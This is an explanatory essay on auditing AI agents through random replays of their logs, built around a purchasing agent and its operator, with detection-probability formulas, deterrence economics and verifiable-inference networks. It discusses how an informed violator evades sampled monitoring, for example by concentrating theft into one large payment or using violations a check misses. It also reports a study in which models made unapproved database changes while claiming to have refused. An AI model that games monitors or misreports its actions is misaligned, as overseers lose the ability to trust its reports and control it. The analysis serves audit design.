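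If some checks must happen during the run, each segment should have its own independent draw, so there is no quota to run out. At an audit rate of 5%, the purchasing agent's auditor would then make between about 36 and 64 checks on most days instead of exactly 50. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a way to make such draws verifiable, using airport security as the example. In the morning, the security agency picks a secret number and locks it in cryptographically, so it can't change the number later. Officials then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to get the day's key. A fixed formula combines the key with each traveller's name to determine whether that traveller is checked. Travellers can't predict the result because they don't know the secret number, but when the agency reveals it in the evening, they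 can verify that the officials followed the formula. The same method could choose which payments to hold for review before the money leaves. However, anyone inside the agency who knows the secret number can work out the results in advance and warn a friend.

An auditor also needs a way to prove that past draws were fair without revealing future ones. Publishing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, proves that past draws were fair but also reveals future draws if the auditor uses the same seed again. *CSAR*, by Backes, Druschel and colleagues, gives the example of internet providers that bill customers on a random sample of their traffic. Customers want to verify that the sampling is random, but if they could predict it, they could lower their bills by holding back traffic whenever a sample was due. In CSAR, anyone can use a public key to verify the random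 numbers used so far, but only the holder of the matching secret key can compute the next one. A fresh beacon value for every draw serves the same purpose.

Even when nobody can predict the next draw, past checks reveal the auditor's habits. Jin and colleagues consider a client who checks blocks of a model's training. They warn that a provider who sees these checks during the run can estimate how often they happen and which blocks the client prefers, then tamper with other blocks. They suggest sampling uniformly or changing strategy often, and recommend drawing the sample after the run wherever possible, so that the provider has no checks to learn from while it works. A midnight draw would put the purchasing agent in the same position, because when it makes a payment at noon, the random value that will decide whether anyone replays that payment does not yet exist.

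But a new run begins each day, and the operator remembers which segments it had to open in earlier ones. If the auditor checks $100,000 payments more often than $20 ones, the operator will notice within weeks. Uniform sampling would give the operator no such pattern to exploit, but most of the checks would go to the most common payments, however small. An auditor who wants to favour large payments should assume that the operator knows the audit rate for each payment size, and choose rates that still deter it. NoCherry already treats the rate as public and has the owner sign it, along with the hashes, before the draw.

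## The chance that a sample catches a violation

The operator and the auditor can each calculate how likely the auditor is to catch the operator if they know the number of violations, k, among the n segments of the log, and either the number of segments in the sample, m, or the audit rate, p. For now, assume that the operator can't redraw the sample and that a replay always recognises a violation.

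### Counting the samples that miss

Suppose the purchasing agent's auditor draws exactly 50 of the day's 1,000 segments, and 50 of the 1,000 contain dishonest payments. It is easiest to start with the chance that the sample misses them all. The first segment in the sample is honest with probability 950/1,000. If it is, 949 of the remaining 999 are honest, so the second is honest with probability 949/999, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives about 0.072, which leaves a detection probability of 0.928. In general:

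detection probability = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top of the fraction is the number of samples with no violations, and the bottom is the number of all possible samples. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. With a single violation, the chance of catching it is m/n, or 5% here.

If the auditor makes a separate random draw for each segment, the formula is simpler. Each violation escapes with probability 1 − p, so all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k:

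detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For 50 dishonest payments and an audit rate of 5%, this gives 0.923, almost the same as before. The two methods can differ more in a short log. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 100 items, half of them bad, and an audit rate of 1%. A fixed sample of one item finds a bad one 50% of the time, but separate draws find one only 39.5% of the time, because they select nothing in 37% of cases.

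For the purchasing agent, separate draws give these detection probabilities:

| Audit rate | Average cost per day | 1 violation | 5 violations | 10 violations | 50 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | $100 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | $200 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 20% | $400 | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |

### Why the length of the log hardly matters

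This calculation has a well-known use in cloud storage. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) describe how a client that has deleted its copy of a file can check that the storage company still has it, without downloading it. The client first divides the file into blocks and computes a cryptographic tag for each. Later it names some blocks at random, and the company must combine those blocks and their tags into a short proof. In a longer version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, they calculate that if the company has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of detecting the corruption.

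A much longer file would need almost the same sample. If 1% of the blocks are bad, each draw has about a 99% chance of missing them, however many blocks there are, and 0.99 multiplied by itself 459 times is just under 0.01. Short files need somewhat fewer draws, because every good block that the client draws leaves a higher share of bad ones behind. The exact formula gives these sample sizes for a 99% chance of detection when 1% of segments are bad:

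| Segments in the log | Bad segments | Sample needed | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 368 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 448 | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 458 | 0.46% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 459 | 0.046% |

A fixed sample size works only if the number of violations grows with the log. Suppose the agent's business grows to 10,000 payments a day, but the operator still makes 50 dishonest ones. A sample of 50 now has only a 22% chance of catching any of them. To get back to 92%, the auditor has to keep the audit rate at 5% and replay 500 segments. A fixed sample size therefore works much better for faults that affect a steady share of the agent's work, such as a wrong setting, than for an operator who only wants to steal a certain sum.

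Ateniese and colleagues accept that a spot check will probably miss a single corrupted block, so they make small losses harmless. Before storing the file, the client adds redundant blocks from which it can rebuild a few missing ones, and hides which blocks protect which. The company then has to damage many blocks to destroy any data, and a sample easily detects that much damage. With reasonable settings, the chance of destroying data unnoticed falls from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. This method can't recover a stolen payment, because the other 999 payments in the log can't be used to rebuild it. A cap on payment size would still make a large theft easier to detect by forcing it into several segments.

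### Habits and single acts

Sampling is good at catching violations that an agent repeats often. If a purchasing agent skips an approval step on 300 of its 1,000 payments, a 1% sample has more than a 95% chance of including at least one of those 300, and reviewing it costs about $20. But the same sample has a 99% chance of missing a single dishonest payment.

Jin and colleagues' calculations for outsourced model training show the same contrast. A provider that skips a quarter of the training steps leaves traces in a quarter of the blocks, and a client who checks 5% of all blocks has an 87.3% chance of detecting it. A provider that alters 10% of the model's weights at a single step may affect only one block, in which case a client who checks half of the blocks has only a 50% chance of detecting the change.

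An informed violator will therefore commit fewer, larger violations. To steal $50,000, the purchasing agent's operator could make 50 false payments of $1,000 or one of $50,000. If each payment has a 5% chance of being audited, making the single payment cuts the chance of detection from 92% to 5%. Jin and colleagues likewise expect an attacker who knows their system to put its changes into as few blocks as possible.

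Some audits only need to find habits. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that researchers at AI companies are approving AI-written code and experiments they don't understand. They propose that auditors choose pieces of work and question the people responsible, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. If a share q of such audits would end in failure, m random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. They give the number of audits needed:

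| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

With one meeting per audit and the suggested limit of about ninety minutes per meeting, 17 audits a quarter would take up to 26 hours of meetings, and 90 audits would take up to 135 hours. When failure rates are low, warning signs are the recommended way to choose what to audit.

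The table assumes that failures are independent. If failures cluster in a few teams, the figures still hold when the auditor draws at random from all the work, because only the overall share of failures matters. They don't hold when the auditor picks one team and asks it about five projects, because the last four projects may add little information to the first.

### Checks that overlook a violation

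A check may also fail to recognise the violation in front of it. Let d be the probability that it succeeds. A violation can now escape in two ways. Either the auditor doesn't draw its segment, with probability 1 − p, or the auditor draws it and overlooks the violation, with probability p(1 − d). The two add up to 1 − pd, so the formula becomes:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − pd)^k

A d of one half has the same effect as halving the audit rate. At an audit rate of 5%, the chance of catching at least one of 50 dishonest payments falls from 92% to 72%.

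The formula assumes that the check misses each violation independently. Suppose instead that the check always catches one kind of fraud and never catches another, and the operator is equally likely to use either. The check still recognises half of all violations on average, but the chance of detection falls to half of 92%, or 46%. An operator who knows which kind the check misses can use only that kind and avoid detection. The value of d is zero for an entry typed at the keyboard, like Northgate's on the supplier list, so a higher audit rate won't help.

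When a program can test for a violation with a written rule, d can be close to 1. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) describes a rule-based auditor that found every labelled violation in ten synthetic logs of 5,000 to 500,000 entries each. But the labels covered only breaches of the program's existing rules, so the test couldn't measure how much misconduct falls outside them.

Reading an agent's own account of its work can be far less reliable than checking what it changed. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents on business databases where some changes required a review board's approval. One family of models made such a change without approval while declaring that it had refused. A reviewer who relied on the transcript would score those runs as safe refusals, but comparing the database before and after revealed the unapproved change.

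### Checks that accuse the innocent

A check that tolerates rounding differences or relies on a reviewer's judgement will sometimes flag an honest segment, whereas exact replay will not. If 1% of checks on honest segments raise an alarm, an auditor who makes 100 checks a day on an honest agent will get about one false alarm a day. If one segment in 1,000 contains a violation and the check always recognises it, 1,000 checks will produce, on average, one true alarm and about ten false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 is correct.

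The auditor should therefore replay a flagged segment a second time before the operator loses its deposit. If the errors in the two replays are independent, both will wrongly flag one honest segment in 10,000. At 100 checks a day, that means one false accusation every 100 days instead of one a day, and about ten out of 11 accusations will be correct. The extra replays cost about $2 a day, because they cover only the flagged segments.

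A second replay will repeat the first one's error if the same cause affects both. The EigenAI tests found no exact matches across two generations of processor, so two replays on the wrong generation could both flag an honest operator. Requiring two alarms also means missing more violations. If each replay independently detects a violation 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time.

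In Jin and colleagues' system, a provider that skips training steps has no genuine data to match its hashes, so the client doesn't have to judge whether a difference is just rounding. The client needs to make that judgement only when the provider may have altered the weights.

### How long a violator lasts

Suppose the operator makes one dishonest payment every day, and the auditor draws 5% of each day's segments. The probability that the operator goes uncaught for t days is 0.95^t. If each round of auditing catches a violator with probability s, catching one takes 1/s rounds on average, or 20 days here. The auditor has a better than even chance of catching the operator within 14 days, but about one such operator in 20 will last more than 58 days. If the checks recognise only half of the violations, the average rises to 40 days.

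Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, apply this reasoning to a service that registers agents and decides which of them may contact each other. They consider what happens if an attacker takes over the service. Auditors pose as ordinary users and send requests whose correct answers they know. For example, they register two agents that are not allowed to communicate and see whether the service connects them. The auditors make m such checks every δ seconds. If the service cheats on a share α of requests, and a check recognises cheating with probability q (their symbol for d), then:

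expected time to detection = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

With four checks every 15 seconds and q = 1, a service that cheats on 30% of requests runs for about 20 seconds on average before auditors catch it, and one that cheats on 1% runs for more than six minutes. The formula assumes that a full interval passes before the first check. If the cheating starts at a random moment, auditors will catch it half an interval sooner on average.

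Laws and colleagues tested the method on a service that cheated 30% of the time, with attacks that three of the four checks could detect. The number of detections matched their prediction, which works out to about 3.6 a minute. But the service attacked all users alike. A service that cheated only one user could answer every auditor correctly and never be caught. Sampling a log of real transactions avoids this weakness, because that user's transactions are in the log too.

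More frequent audits find violations sooner, but they don't necessarily find more of them. Each dishonest payment has the same 5% chance of being checked whether the auditor checks a random 5% of each day's payments every night or a random 5% of the week's payments on Sunday.

When damage persists, each new audit has another chance to find it. *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated storage companies whose files became more corrupted over time. When an auditor checked 100 of 1,000 blocks at every time step, half of the audits of corrupted files missed the corruption. An audit had a 39% chance of finding it when about five blocks were bad, and waiting until 25 were bad would raise that chance to 92%. The best schedule spaced out the audits, which cut fees by about 83% and lowered the miss rate to 7.5%.

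An auditing schedule can have a high success rate per audit and still find damage late. If five more blocks go bad at each step, an auditor who checks at every step has a 78% chance of finding the damage by the second step. An auditor who waits until 25 blocks are bad can't find anything before the fifth step, but runs only one audit instead of five.

Part of the delay in catching a violation comes before sampling can help. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines detection delay for agent logs as the time between a violation and when the record contains enough evidence to reveal it. For instance, if a supplier takes payment for goods it never intends to send, the records may look normal until the delivery date passes.

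An auditor may also have to wait to avoid false alarms. Laws and colleagues designed a separate monitor that compares requests to the service with changes in its database. Legitimate changes can arrive slightly late, so they based the waiting time on the normal spread of delays, allowing only a chosen share of these changes to raise an alarm. In their test, 100 milliseconds was enough. An auditor who compares the purchasing agent's log with a bank statement might have to allow several days.

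### What a clean sample proves

A sample with no violations limits how common violations are likely to be. If a share v of all segments were bad, m random draws would all come up clean with probability (1 − v)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for v gives:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. For 50 clean segments, the upper bound is 5.8%, so a clean sample is still quite possible on a day with more than 50 dishonest payments. After 20 clean days, or 1,000 clean segments, the bound falls to 0.3%, which allows 60 dishonest payments among 20,000.

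This is a 95% upper bound, which means that at any higher rate, a clean sample of this size would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. The probability that the operator is honest also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. If the checks recognise only a share d of violations, the bound rises to about 3/(md). The auditor can combine 20 clean days into one sample only if the agent and its operator behaved in much the same way throughout. After a model update, the auditor may need to start counting again.

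A few clean test runs prove even less. Khurdi gave nine models 20 business tasks each and repeated every task at least eight times, starting each run from a fresh database. No model did damage on every run of any task. In the first group of tests, 13 model-task pairs had at least one damaging run, but on average 80% of a pair's runs were clean. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, one test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

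Khurdi's confidence intervals are slightly stricter than the 3/m rule, because they allow a 2.5% rather than a 5% chance of a misleadingly clean result. The upper bound on the damage rate is 36.9% after eight runs with no damage, and still 20.6% after 16.

Ruling out a single violation takes far more checking. For a 95% chance of catching one dishonest payment among the purchasing agent's 1,000, the auditor would have to replay 950 segments, which would cost $1,900 a day.

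## The audit rate and penalty that make a violation unprofitable

An auditor who replays 5% of the log will miss a single dishonest payment 95% of the time. The operator may still decide not to make the payment if the penalty for being caught is large enough.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's essay first published in 1968, gives the standard way to work this out. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. Criminals have the same motives as everybody else, on this view, but face different costs and benefits. Applied to the purchasing agent's operator, the argument has four premises:

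1. The operator compares what it can expect from a violation with what it can expect from honesty, and picks the better one.
2. It can put a money value on the gain and on the punishment, and it cares only about the average outcome.
3. It knows how likely the auditor is to catch it.
4. Whoever decides on the violation also bears the loss.

Let G be the gain, which the operator keeps if nobody finds the violation. Let L be the loss if caught, which comes on top of giving the gain back. A violation then brings in G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. Honesty earns nothing extra, so it pays at least as well when:

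(1 − p)G − pL ≤ 0, or p ≥ G / (G + L)

With the $10,000 deposit as L, making a $100 theft unprofitable takes an audit rate of about 1%, and a $1,000 theft takes about 9.1%. At the 5% rate used so far, an operator who steals $1,000 can expect to gain $950 and lose $500, so the theft is profitable. A 5% rate deters single thefts only up to $526.

If the operator can keep the stolen money even after the auditor catches it, the condition becomes p ≥ G/L. This raises the required audit rate only from 9% to 10% for a $1,000 theft, but from 50% to 100% for a $10,000 theft. If the operator loses the money when caught, but replaying the log reveals a violation only with probability d, the condition is pd ≥ G/(G + L). A d of one half therefore doubles the rate for a $1,000 theft to 18%. When G/(G + L) is greater than d, even replaying the whole log won't deter the operator.

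### An operator can lose its deposit only once

The formula covers one violation. Suppose the auditor sets the rate at 9.1%, just high enough to make a single $1,000 theft unprofitable, and the operator makes 50 such thefts in a day. If the auditor recovers only the payments in its sample, the operator keeps about 45 of the 50, worth $45,500 on average. It will almost certainly lose its $10,000 deposit, but it still gains about $35,500.

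The auditor can prevent this by treating one failed replay as grounds for a full audit of the day, at a cost of $2,000, and making the operator return everything it stole. The operator now profits only if the sample misses all 50 thefts, which happens less than 1% of the time, and it can expect to lose about $9,500. In general, k thefts have an expected value of:

(1 − p)^k × (kG + L) − L

Suppose each theft gains G and is caught with probability p, and getting caught carries a penalty L. One theft breaks even when 1 − p equals L/(G + L). At that rate, the expected profit from k thefts in a day, (1 − p)^k (kG + L) − L, is never positive, because (1 + G/L)^k is at least 1 + kG/L. So if one theft is unprofitable, several in a day are too, provided the auditor can recover the whole day's takings.

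The formula still works here when thefts happen on different days, although those thefts are harder to recover. An operator who steals $1,000 a day at an audit rate of 9.1% succeeds ten times, on average, before the auditor catches it. By then it has made $10,000, and it loses $10,000, so it breaks even. At 5% it succeeds 19 times on average and ends up $9,000 ahead after the same $10,000 loss.

This relies on the operator losing both the whole deposit and the job. Many networks that sell AI model output take only part of a server's deposit, or stake, each time they catch it cheating, and then let it continue. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a server can exploit this. Suppose a server has staked $10,000, the network checks it on 10% of days, and each detection takes 20% of the remaining stake. Cheating saves the server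 $200 a day, which it keeps even if caught. On the first day the expected penalty is also $200, so cheating breaks even. After five detections the stake has shrunk to $3,277 and the expected daily penalty to $66, but cheating still saves $200 a day.

To make constant cheating unprofitable, the network has to multiply the starting stake by:

1 + δpa / (1 − δ)

Here a is the share of the stake that the server loses at each detection, and δ is roughly the probability that the server is still in the network a day later. The server in the example needs a stake of $13,800 when δ is 0.95. It needs almost $30,000 when δ is 0.99, because it then has longer to benefit from the smaller penalties. Shang and colleagues use values of δ between 0.92 and 0.98, but they also estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day. That implies values of about 0.985 to 0.995, and therefore a larger shortfall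 than they report.

### Rare audits and large penalties

If a violator cares only about the average outcome, an auditor can check half as often and double what the violator stands to lose, G + L, without changing the incentive. Becker concludes that when the punishment is a fine and offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a probability of conviction close to zero and a very high fine. Catching people uses police time, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. He suggests the same reasoning may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but convicted few of them.

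A deposit differs from a fine in one way that weakens this argument. Only offenders pay fines, but every operator has to post a deposit, and the money is then unavailable for anything else. Shang and colleagues put the cost of locking up a stake at 0.013% to 0.020% a day, or about 5% to 7% a year. For the purchasing agent, at 5% a year and with an audit rate just high enough to deter a $1,000 theft, the yearly costs are:

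| Deposit | Audit rate needed | Replay | Locked-up money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9.1% | $66,400 | $500 | $66,900 |
| $100,000 | 0.99% | $7,200 | $5,000 | $12,200 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.10% | $700 | $50,000 | $50,700 |

Raising the deposit to $100,000 saves a lot of money. Raising it to $1 million costs more than it saves.

Becker points out that people who dislike risk are deterred more by a rare, large penalty than by a frequent, small one with the same average, while people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of being caught. He cites studies of seven serious crimes in which the number of offences usually depended more on the probability of conviction than on the severity of punishment, and infers that those offenders liked risk. If operators also like risk, an auditor can't make up for fewer checks by raising the penalty in proportion.

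Honest operators have reason to fear a large penalty, because some checks wrongly accuse them and violations can be accidental. If an auditor makes 100 checks a day and wrongly accuses an honest operator once every 100 days, a $10,000 penalty costs the operator an average of $100 a day. If the auditor instead makes ten checks a day and raises the penalty to $100,000, the average is still $100 a day, but the operator pays $100,000 at once, about every 1,000 days. A large firm might be able to pay that. A small one could go bankrupt, so it may charge more for its services or turn the work down.

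An operator may also have to pay for violations it didn't want, such as the damage that even the most capable model in Khurdi's tests sometimes did. A penalty can push an operator to choose a safer model or restrict the agent's permissions, but it can't deter an error the operator couldn't prevent. Shang and colleagues found in simulations that taking the entire stake at the first detection made every cheating strategy lose heavily. They say deployed systems take only part of the stake because taking all of it would let a single false alarm wipe out an honest operator.

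The last limit is how much the operator owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. The L in the formula is therefore the amount the auditor can collect. If the contract sets a $1 million penalty, an audit rate of 0.1% would deter a $1,000 theft by an operator who could pay in full. But an operator with only $30,000 to lose would expect to make $969 from that theft at that rate, and deterring it takes a rate of 3.2%.

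### What the operator believes about the rate

The operator acts on the audit rate it expects, which may differ from the true one. If the true rate is 9.1% but the operator thinks it is 1%, it will expect an average profit of $890 from a $1,000 theft. The auditor will catch about one such theft in 11 without preventing any.

After 20 days at a 9.1% audit rate, about 1,800 of an operator's 20,000 segments will have been opened, enough for the operator to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. A new operator has no such record. Announcing the rate strengthens deterrence if new operators believe the announcement and would otherwise have guessed too low, but weakens it if they would have guessed too high. A language-model agent can take the audit rate into account only if its instructions or training convey it, so announcing the rate to the operator may not affect the agent.

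The auditor knows its own audit rate but has to guess G, what the operator could gain, and the size of a payment can be misleading. If the agent pays a genuine supplier $1,000 for goods worth $900, the operator may get only a small kickback, but if a $1,000 payment buys a competitor's secrets, the gain could be far more than $1,000.

### Who pays when the agent breaks the rules

With a software agent, one party may choose the violation, another may profit from it and a third may pay the penalty. For example, a language model picks the supplier, the owner of Northgate gets the money, and the firm that runs the agent loses its deposit. A fine has no direct effect on a program that owns nothing, so to work, the penalty has to fall on someone who can change what the agent does.

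A penalty taken from a deposit affects the operator quickly because someone else already holds the money. The operator can respond by choosing a different model, requiring approval for new suppliers or lowering the agent's spending limit. The deposit fails if the operator can withdraw it before the auditor has finished. Shang and colleagues propose keeping the stake at risk for a period after a server asks to leave, with the amount at risk falling steadily to zero. For the purchasing agent, it would be safer to hold the full deposit until the auditor has checked the final day's log. The operator could also pledge the same $10,000 to several clients and cheat them all while risking only one penalty. Even a well-protected deposit can reduce competition. In a later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell notes that asset requirements can shut out people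 who would have done the work properly but don't have the money.

Making the operator liable puts its other assets at risk too, though an operator can limit this risk by running the agent through a company that owns almost nothing. Liability insurance would provide more money for victims, but an operator with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. The law could require insurance. An insurer that can see how carefully the operator supervises its agent will charge careless operators more. If the insurer can't see this, the operator has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the agent's mistakes.

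Liability can also fall on someone other than the person who made the decision. If an employee adds Northgate to the supplier list and takes the money, the firm loses $10,000 and the employee may lose only their job. The firm then has to detect and punish the theft itself, and the same calculation applies with a different L.

Losing future work can be a larger penalty than losing the deposit. If the operator makes $200 a day from the client and expects to stay for another 100 days, dismissal adds $20,000 to L, and the audit rate needed to deter a $1,000 theft falls from 9.1% to 3.2%. The threat is much weaker against an operator who is about to leave or who can return under a new name. It is also hard to believe if the client has no other supplier. Taking the agent out of use stops it from doing further damage, but affects its earlier choices only if its training or instructions made those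 choices depend on the risk of removal.

Retraining is the only one of these penalties that acts on the model. Suppose a developer checks a share p of the model's actions during training. A violation scores G if it goes unnoticed and −L if a check finds it, while honest work scores zero. Training makes actions with a higher average score more likely, so it discourages the violation only when p exceeds G/(G + L). This is the same as Becker's condition, with scores in place of money. The developer can make L as large as it likes because a score, unlike a fine, isn't limited by anyone's assets.

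Violations that the checks don't recognise still score G, so training can make them more common. Retraining comes too late to affect the violation that prompted it, and a firm that rents its model from a developer usually can't retrain it alone. Retraining also doesn't help when the operator, rather than the agent, edited the supplier list.

### Proof of Sampling

Several networks in which strangers run AI models for a fee rely on deposits and random checks. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) calculate how often such a network must check its servers. Both were at Hyperbolic, the company that promotes the protocol.

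A user sends a request to a randomly chosen server. With probability p, the protocol picks a second server at random, and the user sends it the same request. If the hashes of the two answers match, each server earns its fee, R. If they don't, the other servers vote on who was wrong, and a server that loses the vote forfeits its fee and pays a penalty, S. The servers share a random seed and use arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, so that honest answers match.

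Computing an answer costs C, so a server that makes one up saves C. If an honest server checks it, it loses R + S. But colluding servers may control a share r of the network, and they will confirm each other's false answers. The chance of being caught is therefore p(1 − r), and honesty pays when:

p(1 − r)(R + S) > C, or p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

With no colluders, this is the same condition as before, where G is the saved computing cost and G + L is the fee plus the penalty. In Zhang and Wang's example, the fee is 1.2 times the computing cost, the penalty is 150 times the computing cost and 10% of servers collude. The required audit rate is 0.735%, so auditing would add less than 1% to the network's work. They say this rate would prevent all fraud if all the servers are rational.

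The rate is so low because the server has so little to gain. Zhang and Wang assume that a false answer, if nobody detects it, earns only the ordinary fee. That is reasonable for a server that quietly runs a cheaper model to save money. But their paper also imagines a user asking the network to analyse a complex governance issue, and somebody with an interest in the outcome might pay for a particular answer. Their general theorem allows for any gain. If a briber pays the server B whenever the network accepts the false answer, the condition becomes:

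p > (C + B) / ((1 − r)(R + S + B))

If an answer costs one cent to compute, the fee in their example is 1.2 cents and the penalty is $1.50. The required rates are then:

| Bribe | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735% |
| $0.10 | 7.6% |
| $1 | 45% |
| $10 | 97% |
| More than $13.51 | No rate is high enough |

Even checking every answer won't deter a bribe above $13.51, because one check in ten goes to a colluder. Using two checkers for each answer raises that limit to about $149, since both would have to be colluders, but it triples the computing work. The network could instead raise the penalty, but to deter a $100 bribe at the original checking rate of 0.735%, the penalty would have to rise from $1.50 to about $15,000. If the model's answer decides whether Northgate receives a $100,000 payment, a $100 bribe would be easy to afford.

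Zhang and Wang also assume that two wrong answers never match unless the servers colluded. But if two servers separately switched to the same cheaper model, the shared seed might give them identical wrong answers, and each would then confirm the other's work.

Hyperbolic says that Proof of Sampling has since been integrated into EigenLayer, a platform that lets people pledge money already staked on the Ethereum blockchain as a guarantee for other services. EigenCloud's *AVS Spotlight* also describes the partnership and suggests using the protocol for model training and transfers between blockchains. Both accounts are promotional, so they are better evidence that the companies are working together than that the audit rate deters violations.

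Other networks combine random checks with penalties in similar ways. *VeriLLM* (2025) also randomly samples the checkers' own calculations to make sure they did the work. In *TAO* (2025), a random audit can catch a wrong answer, as can a volunteer who redoes the calculation for a reward. If audits and volunteers together check 5% of answers, and a check misses one error in a thousand, they catch a cheating server 4.995% of the time. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the server stands to lose at least 19 times what it would gain.

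Alves and colleagues argue that cheating on EigenAI has a negative expected value at any reasonable rate of challenges, because verification costs little compared with the potential gains from fraud. Cheap verification makes frequent checks affordable, but it doesn't change the operator's expected profit from cheating at a given challenge rate. Larger gains from fraud make cheating more attractive, so the argument needs a comparison between those gains and the stake.

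Shang and colleagues tested EigenAI, VeriLLM and a third system, Sertn, against their own model. All three pass the test for a single violation. But a server that always cheated would earn 5.4% to 8.2% more than an honest one at EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% more at VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% more at Sertn. Shang and colleagues calculated these figures from estimated prices and penalties, and nobody had observed servers making such profits. The figures include only the money saved by running a cheaper model, so a server that takes bribes could earn much more.

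## Why auditors may not check, and what a binding rate changes

The deterrence condition determines whether the operator will cheat at a given audit rate. But every replay costs money. If the threat of a replay keeps the operator honest, every replay ends in a pass, so an auditor who is free to choose has good reason to stop. An operator who expects the auditor to stop will start cheating.

### The inspection game

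Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as the inspection game. The smallest version has two players with two choices each. Here the client does its own auditing. For a single payment, the operator either stays honest or steals $1,000, and the client either replays the segment for $2 or skips it. A replay that exposes a theft gets the client its $1,000 back, and the operator loses its $10,000 deposit, which for now goes to a third party. Neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Each cell shows the client's result first and the operator's second:

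| | Operator is honest | Operator steals |
|---|---|---|
| Client replays | −$2, $0 | −$2, −$10,000 |
| Client skips | $0, $0 | −$1,000, +$1,000 |

Every cell gives one side a reason to change. If the operator is honest, the client would rather skip. If the client skips, the operator would rather steal, in which case the client would rather replay, and then the operator would rather be honest. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. If the client replays with probability p and the operator steals with probability q:

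- the operator is indifferent at the break-even rate from the deterrence condition, p = G/(G + L), which is 9.1% here
- the client is indifferent when q × $1,000 = $2, so q = 0.2%

In general, the operator steals a fraction q = c/h of payments, where c is the cost of a check and h is the harm that a catch averts. The client checks at exactly the rate that should deter theft, but the operator still steals one payment in 500, because the client would stop checking if thefts were any rarer.

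Treating the day's 1,000 payments as separate games gives about two thefts and 91 replays a day, and the client catches one theft every five or six days. Its average loss is $2 per payment, or $2,000 a day, which is what a full audit costs, so being free to skip replays saves it nothing. The two amounts are equal because the client is willing to choose at random only if skipping costs as much on average as replaying, and replaying always costs $2.

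The precise rates are less reliable than the reasoning behind them, which is that a client who never finds anything will check less. Real operators don't steal at random exactly once in 500 payments, and few know what a check is worth to the client.

### Whether penalties reduce violations

If the deposit doubles to $20,000, the client's audit rate falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. The theft rate stays at 0.2%, because the deposit doesn't appear in the formula for q. The client spends $95 a day on replays instead of $182, but more thefts get through, so its total loss is still $2,000.

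Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew this conclusion about criminals and the police. Under a wide range of conditions, he argued, a harsher penalty leaves the amount of crime unchanged and leads the police to enforce the law less often. To reduce crime, a government has to change what the police gain or lose by enforcing the law. The purchasing agent's numbers work the same way:

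| | Audit rate | Theft rate | Client's loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 9.1% | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| $20,000 deposit | 4.8% | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| Replay costs $1 | 9.1% | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| Client keeps the $10,000 deposit | 9.1% | 0.018% | $182 |

In the last row, the penalty does reduce theft, because a bigger deposit gives the client more reason to check. The bigger deposit would also give the client a reason to make false accusations, but exact replay limits that danger because anyone can repeat the test.

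Changing the enforcer's incentives does not always reduce crime. In an experiment, Adamson and Rentschler (2025, *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*) varied how severely an officer was reprimanded for punishing innocent people. Stronger reprimands reduced false punishments and raised civilians' incomes but did not change the amount of crime.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, made two objections to Tsebelis's argument. First, it fails if the enforcer moves first by announcing a policy and sticking to it. Second, even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the choices are all-or-nothing and the change in the penalty is small enough. Many offenders choose how much to steal or pollute, so they may respond to a higher penalty by stealing or polluting somewhat less.

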